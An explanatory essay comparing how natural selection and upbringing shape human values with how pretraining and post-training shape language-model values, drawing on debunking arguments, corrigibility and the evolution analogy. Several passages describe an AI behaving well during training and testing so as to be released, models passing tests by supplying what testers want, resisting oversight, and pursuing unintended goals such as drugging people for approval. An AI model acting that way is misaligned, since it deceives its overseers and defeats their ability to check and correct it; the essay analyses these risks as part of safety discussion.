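# Gradient Descent and Human Upbringing as Sources of Trustworthy Values

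## Two ways of acquiring values, and what it means to trust them

Most of the AI systems people talk to are large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. Developers train these models instead of writing out their conduct rule by rule. They train them first on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by humans, and then on examples and ratings of the behaviour they want. This training produces dispositions that look much like values, in the ordinary sense of what someone tends to pursue, protect or refuse to do. For example, a model will usually help with a tax form, refuse to help with a poisoning, and admit a mistake. Humans instead get their values through natural selection, childhood and culture.

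Many people who worry about AI trust values that come from human upbringing and distrust values that come from training. This asymmetric trust may be sensible, or it may be a prejudice in favour of the familiar. Deciding which it is takes some knowledge of how each process works, and some care over the word "trust", which people use for several different things.

### The human route

Natural selection makes a gene more common if it helps its carriers or their relatives leave more copies of it. Biologists call this success genetic fitness. Nobody sets a target for this process, but over many generations it has left humans with innate drives, meaning things that the brain finds rewarding or unpleasant before any learning. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay about AI that would learn the way brains do, gives pain, eating when hungry and various social drives as examples.

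Reproduction itself is not among these rewards. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains that an animal rewarded only for surviving or having offspring would receive the reward far too late to learn anything from it. Selection instead left animals with intermediate rewards such as food, warmth, play, exploration, company and imitation. These vary by species. Young squirrels attend to acorns, for example, while human infants attend to faces and voices.

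The essay sets out a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, of how a child's brain learns under such drives. Byrnes divides the brain into a "steering subsystem" and a "learning subsystem". The steering subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the innate drives and changes little during life. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, starts out nearly blank and builds up a model of the world, while signals from the steering subsystem mark some outcomes as good and others as bad. A scientist who blunders in front of a colleague she admires feels shame, even though no fixed circuit in the brainstem can contain the concept of a scientist. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that certain circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls "Thought Assessors", learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Each one starts with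 many inputs, keeps those that help it predict a particular innate reaction, and loses the rest. For example, a baby laughs when something is slightly alarming but plainly safe, such as tickling. The assessor for laughter picks up the learned patterns that go along with such situations, and years later a joke will set it off. In the same way, a learned idea of professional standing can come to trigger an evolutionarily old kind of discomfort.

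The details remain speculative, as the essay's sympathetic author admits, but some evidence fits. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if selection had put most of the species-specific detail into the steering part of the brain.

Innate drives determine very little about which language a person speaks or what they count as theft. A young songbird, for example, has an innate urge to match the song of older birds, but the song itself comes from its tutor. Dopamine neurons in the bird's brain respond to whether each note it sings is closer to the tutor's version or further away. A child likewise brings a readiness to imitate and a desire for approval, but most of what it learns comes from its upbringing, meaning its parents, peers, institutions and culture. Nielsen (2025), in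 *Notes on deep atheism*, cites the historian Tom Holland, who argued in *Dominion* that ideas from the Christian gospels reshaped what the world counts as good behaviour, particularly kindness. If Holland is even partly right, some of the values people have in mind when they say they trust human values are about two thousand years old and not genetically encoded.

### The model's route

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers that together determine what output follows from a given input. Gradient descent is the procedure that trains it, by changing those numbers slightly, again and again, in the direction that lowers the network's error. If θ stands for all the numbers and L(θ) for the error, each step replaces θ with

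θ − η∇L(θ).

The gradient, ∇L(θ), measures how fast the error rises as each number increases. The minus sign means each number moves in the direction that reduces the error, and η keeps the step small.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the error measures how badly the network predicted the next piece of a text. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability was 0.20, the error is about 1.61, and an adjustment that raises the probability to 0.25 lowers the error to about 1.39. The error does not measure truth or kindness. But *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that prediction requires a lot of the network. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, it needs a method of multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that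 he secretly wants, it needs some model of what the two of them want and believe. Pretraining therefore produces a network that can portray many characters, or personas. The claim of value inheritance, that a model trained on human data takes on human values as well as knowledge of them, starts from this fact.

Post-training then shapes the model's conduct. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the same numbers to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Somebody has to decide which replies are helpful and which are harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a long description of the character it hopes for, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Claude also uses this document to generate training conversations and rank possible responses, according to Anthropic's accompanying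 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*. Askell and colleagues call their training methods "imperfect and imprecise".

Anthropic also compares shaping Claude to raising a child, but notes that it has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and a commercial incentive that may affect which traits it brings out. One could add that a child is born with drives its parents did not choose and cannot switch off. A network starts from random numbers, and the signal that trains it comes from outside and normally stops when training stops.

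| Process | What changes | Signal | Who chooses the signal | What passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How common each gene is in a population | Copies left in later generations | Nobody | Genes, including those that build innate drives |
| Learning during a human life | Connections in one brain | Innate drives, and other people's teaching and approval | Nobody chose the drives; parents, peers and institutions choose much of the rest | Language, norms and skills, through teaching and imitation |
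| Pretraining | Numbers in a network | Error in predicting text | Developers, who pick the task and the texts | The numbers, in exact copies |
| Post-training | The same numbers | Examples, ratings and rewards | Developers, with the people and models they use as raters | The adjusted numbers, in exact copies |

No row in the lower half of the table matches a row in the upper half. Marks and colleagues likewise call the training of language models quite unlike either evolution or human learning. People disagree about which rows come closest. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) discusses the picture in which evolution, a slow outer process, produced a much faster inner one, learning within a lifetime. Much depends on whether gradient descent resembles the outer process or the inner one. The evolution analogy assumes it resembles the outer one, and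 says that training will produce AI with unintended wants just as selection for fitness produced humans who want things other than fitness.

### Three meanings of trust

Someone who calls a person's values trustworthy may mean simply that the values are good. That judgement concerns the content of the values and leaves open how the person will act. A kind but badly informed doctor, for example, can do a lot of damage. Askell and colleagues trace most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom that turns good values into good actions.

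More often, people who say they trust someone mean that they expect dependable conduct in familiar kinds of cases. Customers trust a pharmacist to fill a prescription without any opinion about what she wants from life. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about image classifiers in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* They fail on doctored pictures that would fool no human, but may still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. (Carlsmith wrote the essay in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, and is a lead author of Claude's constitution.) But dependability always covers a limited range of cases. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* distinguishes safe inputs from dangerous ones, which give an AI a real opportunity to go against the people in charge of it. Following instructions on every safe input is some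 evidence that an AI is dependable, but what it would do on a dangerous input depends on how what it learned in familiar cases generalises to new ones.

In the most demanding sense, to trust values is to think that their holder could run things permanently, with no one able to overrule it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls an AI that meets this standard a sovereign. He contrasts it with a corrigible AI, which accepts correction and avoids seizing power even if its values are imperfect. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for something like corrigible AI, partly because it can have much stranger motives than a sovereign and still be safe. The bar for a sovereign is so high because of the fragility of value, the claim that pursuing slightly wrong values to the extreme produces a world with almost nothing of worth.

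A model's values and its acceptance of human oversight can vary independently, and Askell and colleagues consider each combination. If a model has good values and accepts oversight, very little is lost by having that oversight. If its values turn out to be bad, the oversight averts disaster. A model with good values that resists oversight might well do no harm, but its makers "were lucky", because people can't yet verify a model's values well. A model with bad values that resists oversight could be catastrophic.

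Everyday trust in people is nearly always trust in dependable conduct, backed by employers, courts and neighbours. The gravest fears about AI concern irrevocable power. Someone who judges a neighbour on dependable conduct and a language model on whether it could be trusted with irrevocable power will find a difference between them, but because he has used two standards, he can't infer anything from it about where values come from.

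### Deep atheism and the charge of inconsistency

Asymmetric trust looks oddest in people who distrust nature. Carlsmith calls this distrust "deep atheism" in his 2024 essay *Deep atheism and AI risk*. Shallow atheism, in his terms, denies that a good God made the world. Deep atheism also withholds trust from other things that might take God's place: nature, tradition, one's parents, even intelligence. There is evidence for distrusting nature, since wasp larvae eat living caterpillars from the inside and old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out.

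Carlsmith takes Yudkowsky as his main example and reconstructs the reasoning behind the attitude. It starts from shallow atheism and a resolve to see things without wishful thinking. It then adds a rule of thumb about probability. For Yudkowsky, a thing has to be a fairly specific way to be good, so goodness is unlikely to arise by chance, just as shaking a box of sand is unlikely to produce a sandcastle. If nobody good has steered the process, the result will probably be indifferent, neither good nor wicked. On this view, intelligence does not help, because it only makes an agent better at getting what it already wanted.

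Carlsmith does not consider this a proof. It depends on one's ethics, since most boxes of sand would count as good if being good only meant containing no suffering. Evidence can also override it, as it does with cars, which exist even though most arrangements of atoms are not cars. Nielsen keeps the name "deep atheism" and likes its link with religion, but finds it awkward because a believer in a cruel God would count as a deep atheist. In his own rival position, "optimistic cosmism", he accepts that the universe at large looks indifferent, but stresses how surprising it is that creatures like humans can build friendly enclaves in it, with immune systems and law courts. If he is right, one can trust something nature has produced locally without trusting nature as a whole.

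Yudkowsky holds that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. He therefore seems to need a reason to trust human values even though the natural process that shaped them is indifferent. Carlsmith offers one on his behalf. If values depend on what creatures like us care about, rather than being facts independent of us, then humans don't need luck to find that human values are good. It is also no coincidence that the things they care about are close at hand, since their values formed in those surroundings. On this account, humans trust these values because they are their own, not because nature produced them. A model whose values really matched would have the same claim to trust, whatever procedure had produced them.

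Asymmetric trust also appears in less philosophical discussions. When *Claude's new constitution* appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026, one commenter saw approximately zero chance that Anthropic's approach would produce a sovereign Claude able to guide humanity to a glorious future. Another asked about a random human who was copied into a computer and then made far more intelligent. The first commenter thought the outcome would be pretty good if the upgrading was done carefully, and expected a glorious future if the commenter were the one upgraded, but considered Claude an alien mind with alien preferences. This commenter granted that human preferences are even harder to inspect or steer than Claude's, but trusted them more because "indexically we have human preferences", meaning that they happen to be ours. Someone else in the thread thought most people were less virtuous than Claude.

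The charge against this attitude can take the form of an argument.

1. Neither process, the one that gave humans their values or the one that gives models theirs, aims at goodness.
2. A process that does not aim at goodness gives no ground for trusting the values that come out of it.
3. So the origin of human values gives no ground for trusting them, and the origin of a model's values gives none either.
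4. Anyone who trusts the one and distrusts the other therefore needs some relevant difference between them.
5. Without such a difference, asymmetric trust is inconsistent.

Premise 1 is clearly true of natural selection and prediction error. It is less clearly true of upbringing and post-training, since parents often try to raise good children and Anthropic explicitly says it wants Claude to have good values. A defender of the charge can reply that parents also want a quiet household and developers also want revenue, and that both got their idea of goodness from the human route. If that reply works, the two routes look more alike than before, which fits the charge.

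Premise 2 may be too strong. Rivers sort pebbles by size without aiming to, and the question is whether blind processes can produce good values in a similar way. Debunking arguments address this question. They hold that a belief or value loses its support if the process behind it does not track the truth. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* connects these arguments with the problem of giving AI the right values.

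The conclusion does not imply that we should trust AI, because one can restore consistency either by trusting both sorts of values or by distrusting both. Carlsmith explores distrusting both in *An even deeper atheism*, prompted by the economist Robin Hanson's objection that future humans will also have values different from ours. Carlsmith recounts the usual story, in which an AI reflects on its messy tangle of motives and could end up valuing anything, and asks, "remind me what part of that doesn't apply to humans?"

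### Six differences that might answer the charge

A difference can meet premise 4 only if it is real and relevant to the kind of trust in question. The candidates are the reliability of the process, shared innate mechanisms, similarity to the truster's own values, track record, limits on power, and ease of testing.

A process's reliability is how often it produces someone decent under ordinary conditions. A process could be reliable in this sense without aiming at anything. Many billions of people have gone through childhood. Developers have trained far fewer large language models, and they keep changing their training methods.

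Humans share some innate machinery before they learn anything, which on Carlsmith's list includes bodies, genes and the basic design of the mind. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares suggest that people wince at another's pain in part because the brain uses some of the same machinery to imagine others and to imagine itself. Natural selection could take that shortcut because people have the same kind of brain as the people they imagine. Gradient descent cannot take it in the same way, since the network has no humanlike brain to reuse. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues more hopefully that if humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AI probably can too, provided that somebody works out how to give it good social motives.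 Lacking the human machinery may also be an advantage for AI. Eric Drexler points out that AI systems have no ancestry of animals struggling to survive and reproduce, so we need not assume that they will resemble animals.

The LessWrong commenter appealed to likeness to the truster's own values. Likeness concerns what the values are, whereas shared machinery concerns what caused them, and either can exist without the other. Siblings with the same drives and upbringing sometimes vote for opposite parties, and a system that works completely differently from its user could in principle want just what its user wants. Likeness also depends on who is doing the trusting, so an intelligent octopus could make the same argument for trusting octopuses.

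Askell and colleagues observe that people usually trust someone's judgement to the degree that they have insight into the person's intentions and abilities, through direct checks, a track record or both. The human track record spans all of history, and much of it is dreadful. The record of language models covers only a few years but an enormous number of conversations. No human or language model has a record of holding total, irrevocable power.

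Limits on power depend more on the holder's situation than on the holder's values. A human tyrant ages, sleeps, and depends on guards and tax collectors, whereas a model can run as many copies at once. Some values may be tolerable only in someone whom others can stop. Another participant in the LessWrong thread took this view and would trust neither Claude nor themselves with Tolkien's One Ring.

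Developers can test an AI in ways that no employer can test a job applicant. They can put the same model through one situation a thousand times, change a single word, and examine the numbers inside it while it responds. This makes an AI's values seem easier to check, but the tests have to measure what they appear to measure. Carlsmith treats it as a central danger that an AI might behave well during training and testing in order to be released later. Job applicants also behave well in interviews, but employers at least know from experience what being interviewed is like.

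## Whether the origin of a value can count against it

Where a belief came from usually has no bearing on whether it is true. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, rejecting the ideas would require finding a flaw in Marx's reasons for them. Rejecting them because of the disease alone would commit the genetic fallacy. The charge of inconsistency against asymmetric trust may seem to make the same mistake, because it sets values aside on the ground that the process that produced them did not aim at goodness.

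Still, some origins do matter. Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* quotes and criticises an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and then you discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. The discovery takes away your grounds for confidence, although it does not show that Napoleon won. You ought to suspend judgement until you have looked the matter up.

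A debunking argument generalises from the pill. Kahane gives it this form:

- *Causal premise:* a certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
- *Epistemic premise:* that process does not track the truth in such matters.
- *Conclusion:* the person is not justified in holding the belief.

A process tracks the truth when the beliefs it produces depend on the facts, as they mostly do with eyesight but not with a coin toss. The causal premise requires the suspect process to explain the belief so fully that it leaves no room for a better explanation. Einstein, for example, might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, but his lack of it casts no doubt on relativity, because he also had good reasons for the theory. Even when the argument succeeds, it does not show that the belief is false or support the opposite belief.

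Values are more vulnerable to this kind of argument than physics is, because we run out of reasons for them sooner. When asked why pain is bad, most people can only repeat that it is. If a belief rests only on an intuition, and that intuition came from something like the pill, there is no other reason to hold the belief.

### Natural selection as the pill

Joyce thinks that natural selection has affected our moral beliefs like a pill that makes people believe something about Napoleon whether or not it is true. On his account, a sense of right and wrong spread among our ancestors because it made them cooperate, and we can explain this without supposing that anything was ever really right or wrong. Beliefs about boulders are different, because the ability to notice boulders helped our ancestors only because there were boulders around, and we can't explain that ability without mentioning them.

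A natural objection is that evolution gave us at most a capacity for moral judgement, and that culture supplied most of the judgements. Joyce answers by imagining a second pill, which gives a person the concept of Napoleon but lets random features of the person's surroundings determine what they believe about him. Those beliefs would be no better justified than those from the first pill, so an appeal to culture helps only if culture tracks moral truth.

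Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) makes a similar argument against realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after long reflection. Street begins with judgements that people accept almost everywhere: that survival is good, that one's own children come before strangers, and that favours should be returned. Creatures who judged the opposite would have endangered themselves and attacked their young, and so left fewer descendants. In her account, selection acted on a cruder tendency to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than on whole moral judgements, which culture and reflection built on that tendency. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might have felt that killing another male's offspring was called for, and human ethics would differ in roughly corresponding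 ways.

The realist now has to explain how selection relates to the truth about value. If the two are unrelated, forming values under the influence of selection is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, since one would arrive only by luck. Street argues that reflection doesn't solve this problem, because people can only examine some of their value judgements in the light of others. If selection has contaminated all of these judgements, it has also contaminated the ones people would use to correct the rest. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, likewise denies that moral reflection is independent enough to avoid the problem.

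Street thinks there is a simpler explanation of our values than the scientific hypothesis that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive truths about value. Someone who feels that a favour calls for a favour in return will tend to return favours, which is an advantage in a group whose members remember who helped them. The judgement connects a circumstance to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and it would do so whether or not it was true. This explanation needs no independent truths about value. It also covers judgements that many people now reject, such as the feeling that outsiders deserve less. A realist can hardly explain that feeling as the perception of a truth.

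Street says at the end of her paper that her argument doesn't depend on Darwin in particular. It applies to any influence that has shaped values extensively and whose effects are best explained without the independent truth about value. Training meets both conditions. A model refuses to help with a poisoning because of the text it learned to predict and the replies its trainers rewarded. The wrongness of poisoning could enter that explanation only through the people who wrote the text and chose the rewards, and their opinions have the evolutionary history that Street describes. So if moral truth is independent of us and her argument works, human values and model values are both suspect, and neither origin is a reason to prefer one to the other.

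### Upbringing as the pill

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in the communist movement in Montreal and kept his egalitarian convictions, which made him wonder what entitled him to them. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he imagines devout identical twins raised apart, one as a Presbyterian and the other as a Catholic. When they meet, each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them. But each realises that in the other's home she would almost certainly have had the other's faith, and Cohen thinks this ought to make it harder for them to go on believing as before.

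The problem also arises outside religion and politics. In 1961 Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. There he came to believe in a distinction between analytic truths, which hold purely because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on something more. Most philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard rejected it, as did Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine. Cohen had worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were not good, but he had to admit that in some sense he believed in the distinction because he had studied at Oxford, and having studied there is no reason to believe it.

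Cohen's argument starts from the premise that it is irrational to hold a belief over a rival one when you know you lack good reason to prefer it. You lack good reason if you cannot justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival belief. In many cases, people can see that their upbringing, rather than better grounds, explains what they believe. Many ordinary convictions are therefore irrational. Cohen was not sure that the argument is sound, and Boot calls it fallacious in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay that reuses Cohen's title.

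Whatever its faults, the argument does not undermine every belief that a different childhood would have changed. Someone who learned as a child that the earth is round might have believed it was flat if his parents had taught him so, but he need not worry, because his evidence is overwhelming. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a blog post about the Oxford case, describes a situation where the worry does apply, in which the Harvard reasons, considered impartially, are at least as strong as the Oxford ones.

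Language models would have had different values with different training, but so would people with a different upbringing. Anyone who holds this against the models therefore needs a reason to think his own values are better founded than theirs, just as someone who believes the earth is round has reason to think that belief better founded than a flat-earther's. Having grown up with his values is not such a reason. Where he and a model agree, he can't say its value is mistaken, only that the model acquired it in the wrong way.

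### Does the argument prove too much?

An argument that discredits nearly everything people believe probably contains a mistake. Kahane raises this worry about philosophers who use evolution to debunk only the views they already dislike. Peter Singer, for example, thinks that utilitarianism survives debunking because natural selection would not have favoured impartial concern for everyone. Kahane objects that impartial concern extends a partial concern that selection did favour. He compares this to telling a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard that his backyard isn't special and he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement.

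*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, a course handout (2011), sets out a common response to Street. If her argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief, and few people will accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. A debunker who rejected reasons for belief altogether would have no reason to believe in evolution, which the argument relies on.

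Sinclair argues that a judgement is not unjustified just because we can explain it without assuming that it is true. People are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in causing the belief. Similarly, an evolved moral capacity and the victim's agony may explain, without any reference to wrongness, why an observer judges that Jones does wrong when he tortures someone. But if the act is wrong because it causes unwanted agony, the observer is responding to what makes it wrong, and would not have condemned it if it had not been wrong. The same would be true of a model that had learned to object to agony.

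A debunker will object that Sinclair has assumed a moral truth to defend moral judgement. Sinclair replies that the burden of proof lies with the debunker, who claimed that the evolutionary story alone shows our judgements to be unconnected to moral truth. The case of Jones is enough to show that this doesn't follow.

None of this restores full confidence. Moral views vary a great deal between cultures, and evolution is unlikely to explain all of them equally well. Kahane says that if we can roughly tell which beliefs evolution has influenced most, we should lower our confidence in proportion, though he also thinks that would-be debunkers underestimate how far the influence reaches. The charge of inconsistency needs a stronger result, because its second premise was that a process which does not aim at goodness gives no ground for trust at all. If such processes only weaken the ground for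 trust, and to different degrees, then one of the two origins could be worse than the other.

### Two ways to keep one's values

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that a realist has to explain why our beliefs about value match independent truths about value. His explanation, which he calls a pre-established harmony, is that survival connects the two. Survival is at least somewhat good, and natural selection favours creatures who think well of whatever helps them to survive. Their beliefs about value therefore tend to match the truths, although the truths neither caused the beliefs nor depend on them.

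The weak point in Enoch's argument is the assumption that survival is good. Evolved creatures would believe this whether or not it was true, so critics say he assumes one of the beliefs in dispute. His defenders can answer that we can't show any human faculty to be reliable without using some human faculty. For example, we check our eyesight by looking. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* examines a later defence of this type of reply and argues that moral realists cannot meet its conditions.

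If Enoch is right, asymmetric trust has some support. Human values came from a process indirectly connected to the good, whereas no model got its values by surviving. A model would have that connection only through human judgements, to the extent that it had learned them accurately. But the support is thin, and it is most convincing for values close to survival, such as care for children. It is much less convincing for fairness to strangers, and the same selection also left people inclined to treat outsiders badly.

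Street wants to give up the idea that truths about value are independent of our attitudes, but keep the values. On the kind of view she favours, something is good for a person to pursue if he would still judge it good after examining all his value judgements in the light of one another and of the facts. Breaking one's bones is bad because evolved creatures' attitudes make it bad, so it is no coincidence that they think it is. People can still be wrong by the standard their own attitudes set. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment, for example, is mistaken if he would drop the idea after such an examination.

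On this view, which Carlsmith used on Yudkowsky's behalf, human values are privileged only because they are ours, and a model's values would be equally privileged if they held up under our reflection. A model with alien values would not be mistaken by its own standards. It is also unclear who "we" are. Cohen's twins might reflect for a lifetime and still belong to different churches, in which case "our values" would mean only each twin's own values. It can be sensible on this view to distrust a model for having the wrong values, but only after finding out what its values are, because being a product of training is not itself a fault.

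### When an AI meets these arguments

Dale and Saad ask what debunking arguments mean for people who choose an AI's values. If a sweeping argument like Street's succeeds, nobody knows which values to choose. If only narrower arguments succeed, such as those against vengeance or favouritism towards our own species, designers may have to drop those values or give them less weight. Even if designers knew exactly which values to aim for, a capable AI would come across debunking arguments on its own and might change its values in response.

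Debunking arguments can cause trouble even when they are unsound. Dale and Saad describe an engineer whose values are correct but whose evidence misleadingly suggests that evolution has debunked them. It still seems wrong for her to build those values into a machine. They also doubt that Street's position avoids this problem. The claim that our attitudes determine what is good seems itself to be independent of our attitudes, so someone could try to debunk it too. And if what is right depends on what people would accept with full information, then information about evolution could change what is right. For example, someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong might drop that belief after learning where it came from.

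Hiding debunking arguments from an AI would probably fail, because it could find them online or work them out. An AI that first met them after its release might change its values while in use. Training an AI to accept a few good debunking arguments is also risky. It might learn to reject favouritism towards humans as tribalism and go on to reject the importance of friends and family. It might also apply the lesson to the values its makers gave it, since humans often influence others in ways that have nothing to do with truth. Dale and Saad point out that efforts to shape people's goals sometimes backfire this way in families, politics and religion.

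Dale and Saad advise erring towards AI that changes its values too little, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while the right response would not make a dangerous AI safe. People can also fix a failure to change later, as long as the AI remains open to correction. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, and letting it act only when most or all members agree. In their illustration, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. The three read invented evidence that debunks the belief that early death is bad, then vote on whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against prevents the killing. Dale and Saad propose testing this approach, and concede that it is poorly suited to motorway driving, where doing nothing is also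 dangerous.

Those who give this advice don't assume that human values are sound. They think that, judging by humanity's moral record, an AI that followed human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

### What a copy loses and what it can gain

Human values shape a model's values through the training text and the rewards. It seems to follow that a model's values can be no better than the values they came from. Dale and Saad note that an AI that imitates people who handle debunking arguments badly will handle them badly too. Its creators' errors about value can also pass into it. The copying may add new faults as well. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reports the worry that AI will repeat human racism and also find new, better-hidden forms of it.

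Training, however, copies many people rather than one, and the copy can be more accurate than any of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge answers yes-or-no moral questions correctly 80% of the time. A copy that reverses the judge's answer at random in 5% of cases will be right only 77% of the time. But if three such judges make independent mistakes, their majority answer will be right about 90% of the time. A copy of the majority answer, with the same 5% of reversals, will be right about 86% of the time, compared with 80% for each judge.

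The gain depends on the judges' mistakes being independent. A panel that includes both of Cohen's twins, or graduates of both his universities, may cancel out some of the biases each acquired from their upbringing or education. It will not cancel out any bias that natural selection left in the whole species, because every human judge shares it. On questions that most people get wrong, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single judge.

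Learners can also surpass their teachers because judging a performance is often easier than giving one. Dale and Saad cite an experiment in which a model that started from random movements learned to do a backflip from about a thousand choices between two attempts, made by a person who didn't need to be able to do one. Similarly, a short-tempered rater can prefer the more patient of two replies, and a model that learned from such choices might be more patient than the rater. But a rater who enjoys flattery will reward it, so while selection removes the faults that raters notice and dislike, it may strengthen the ones they like.

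### How much origin matters after a test

Besides debunking, origin can count against a value through the track record of the process that produced it. If a factory has turned out many faulty kettles, one has a reason to be wary of the next one, whatever the factory was aiming at. Hill uses similar grounds to defend demanding more transparency from AI than from people, which some philosophers call a double standard because people's decisions are also opaque. Hill replies that what matters about a class of decision-makers is how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are. Human processes have changed slowly and are much alike from person to person, while AI systems change fast and differ from one another. This is a good reason to be less sure about a new model than about a new neighbour, but a weaker reason to think humans safe with powers that no human has ever held.

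How much a bad record counts depends on what else one can find out. As an illustration, with invented figures that are not estimates for humans or models, suppose process A yields acceptable values 80% of the time and process B 40% of the time. Suppose also that a test passes 95% of acceptable value sets and 30% of unacceptable ones.

If each process produces a thousand value sets, 760 of A's 800 acceptable sets pass the test, as do 60 of its 200 unacceptable ones, so about 93% of the sets that pass (760 of 820) are acceptable. For B, 380 of the 400 acceptable sets pass, as do 180 of the 600 unacceptable ones, so the share is about 68% (380 of 560). A second test with the same pass rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first, raises both percentages further.

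| | Before any test | After one pass | After two independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | 80% | 93% | 98% |
| Process B | 40% | 68% | 87% |

Each test passed multiplies the odds that a value set is acceptable by 0.95/0.30, or a little over three. A starts with odds of 4 to 1 and B with odds of 2 to 3, so A's odds are six times B's, and they stay six times B's however many tests both pass. Origin therefore always matters, but the gap between the percentages falls from 40 points to 25 after one pass and 11 after two. A value set from B that has passed twice deserves more trust than an untested one from A, so it is a mistake to always prefer A, tested or not, even though A is the better process.

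This argument depends on the 30% figure holding when the test is repeated. The second pass is much weaker evidence if the unacceptable value sets that passed the first test tend to pass the second for the same reason. In the worst case, their holders know what the testers hope to see and supply it every time, so they pass as often as the holders of acceptable values do. Passing then doesn't change the odds, so the figures stay at 80% and 40% however often the test is repeated, and the origin is the only evidence left.

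## The evolution analogy and the objections to it

When tests cannot show whether an AI's values are good, people have to reason from the process that produced them. The best-known attempt is the evolution analogy, which Yudkowsky and Soares present in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of their 2025 book. They know that natural selection and gradient descent differ in many ways, but they rely on one similarity, which is that each blindly adjusts the inside of something until its outward behaviour meets a requirement.

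### From sugar to sucralose

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains the main example, the human taste for sugar. Prehistoric people who looked for energy-rich food were more likely to survive. Selection favoured people who enjoyed the taste of sugar rather than people who desired energy as such, and this taste led them to energy-rich food while most sweet things were nourishing. Modern people have far more control over what they eat, and they have invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Contraception has similarly weakened the link between the desire for sex and having children.

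The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Natural selection favoured behaviour that spread genes, but it could shape that behaviour only through the drives that caused it.
2. The resulting drives matched genetic fitness only in surroundings like those in which they evolved.
3. Once humans had the technology, they satisfied these drives in ways that did nothing for fitness.
4. Gradient descent also strengthens whatever inner causes happen to produce the desired behaviour.
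5. A much more capable AI will have options that it never had in training.
6. It will therefore probably pursue things that its trainers did not intend and could not have predicted.

The book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* raises the question of whether training would correct an AI that wanted the wrong things. The analogy suggests that it might not, because a wrong want can be harmless in training. A sweet tooth was no disadvantage to people who lived on fruit and honey. AI Frontiers gives the example of a model that learns from human approval and later finds that it can get more approval by drugging people until they express happiness. The model might instead have acquired an odd preference best satisfied by something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares makes the same point with Oreos and Doritos. A small gap between what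 people wanted and what was good for them became a big one when technology improved.

The six steps do not by themselves imply a catastrophe. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases the core claim as the view that we can predict little about what a mind will want in new conditions from its origin in selection or training. That uncertainty doesn't show that an AI will want something terrible. To predict a catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares also need value to be fragile, so that nearly all unintended values are bad, and developers to be unable to find and fix the problems in time. In their book, they concede that only a fool would build an AI that killed everyone if every such problem showed up early and had an easy solution. But they argue that some problems will stay hidden until an AI has thought for a long time or built other AIs.

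The analogy is older than the book. In *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that evolution's simple criterion of fitness had "shattered into a thousand values" when it produced the first real minds. By 2022 he and Soares were using the analogy to predict a disaster that Soares named the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many fields and the training that had kept it well behaved stops working. They thought something similar had happened to humans, who lived for a long time in ways that roughly served their fitness and then quickly acquired contraception and much else. Most of the published objections respond to this version.

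### Fitness as a measure of selection

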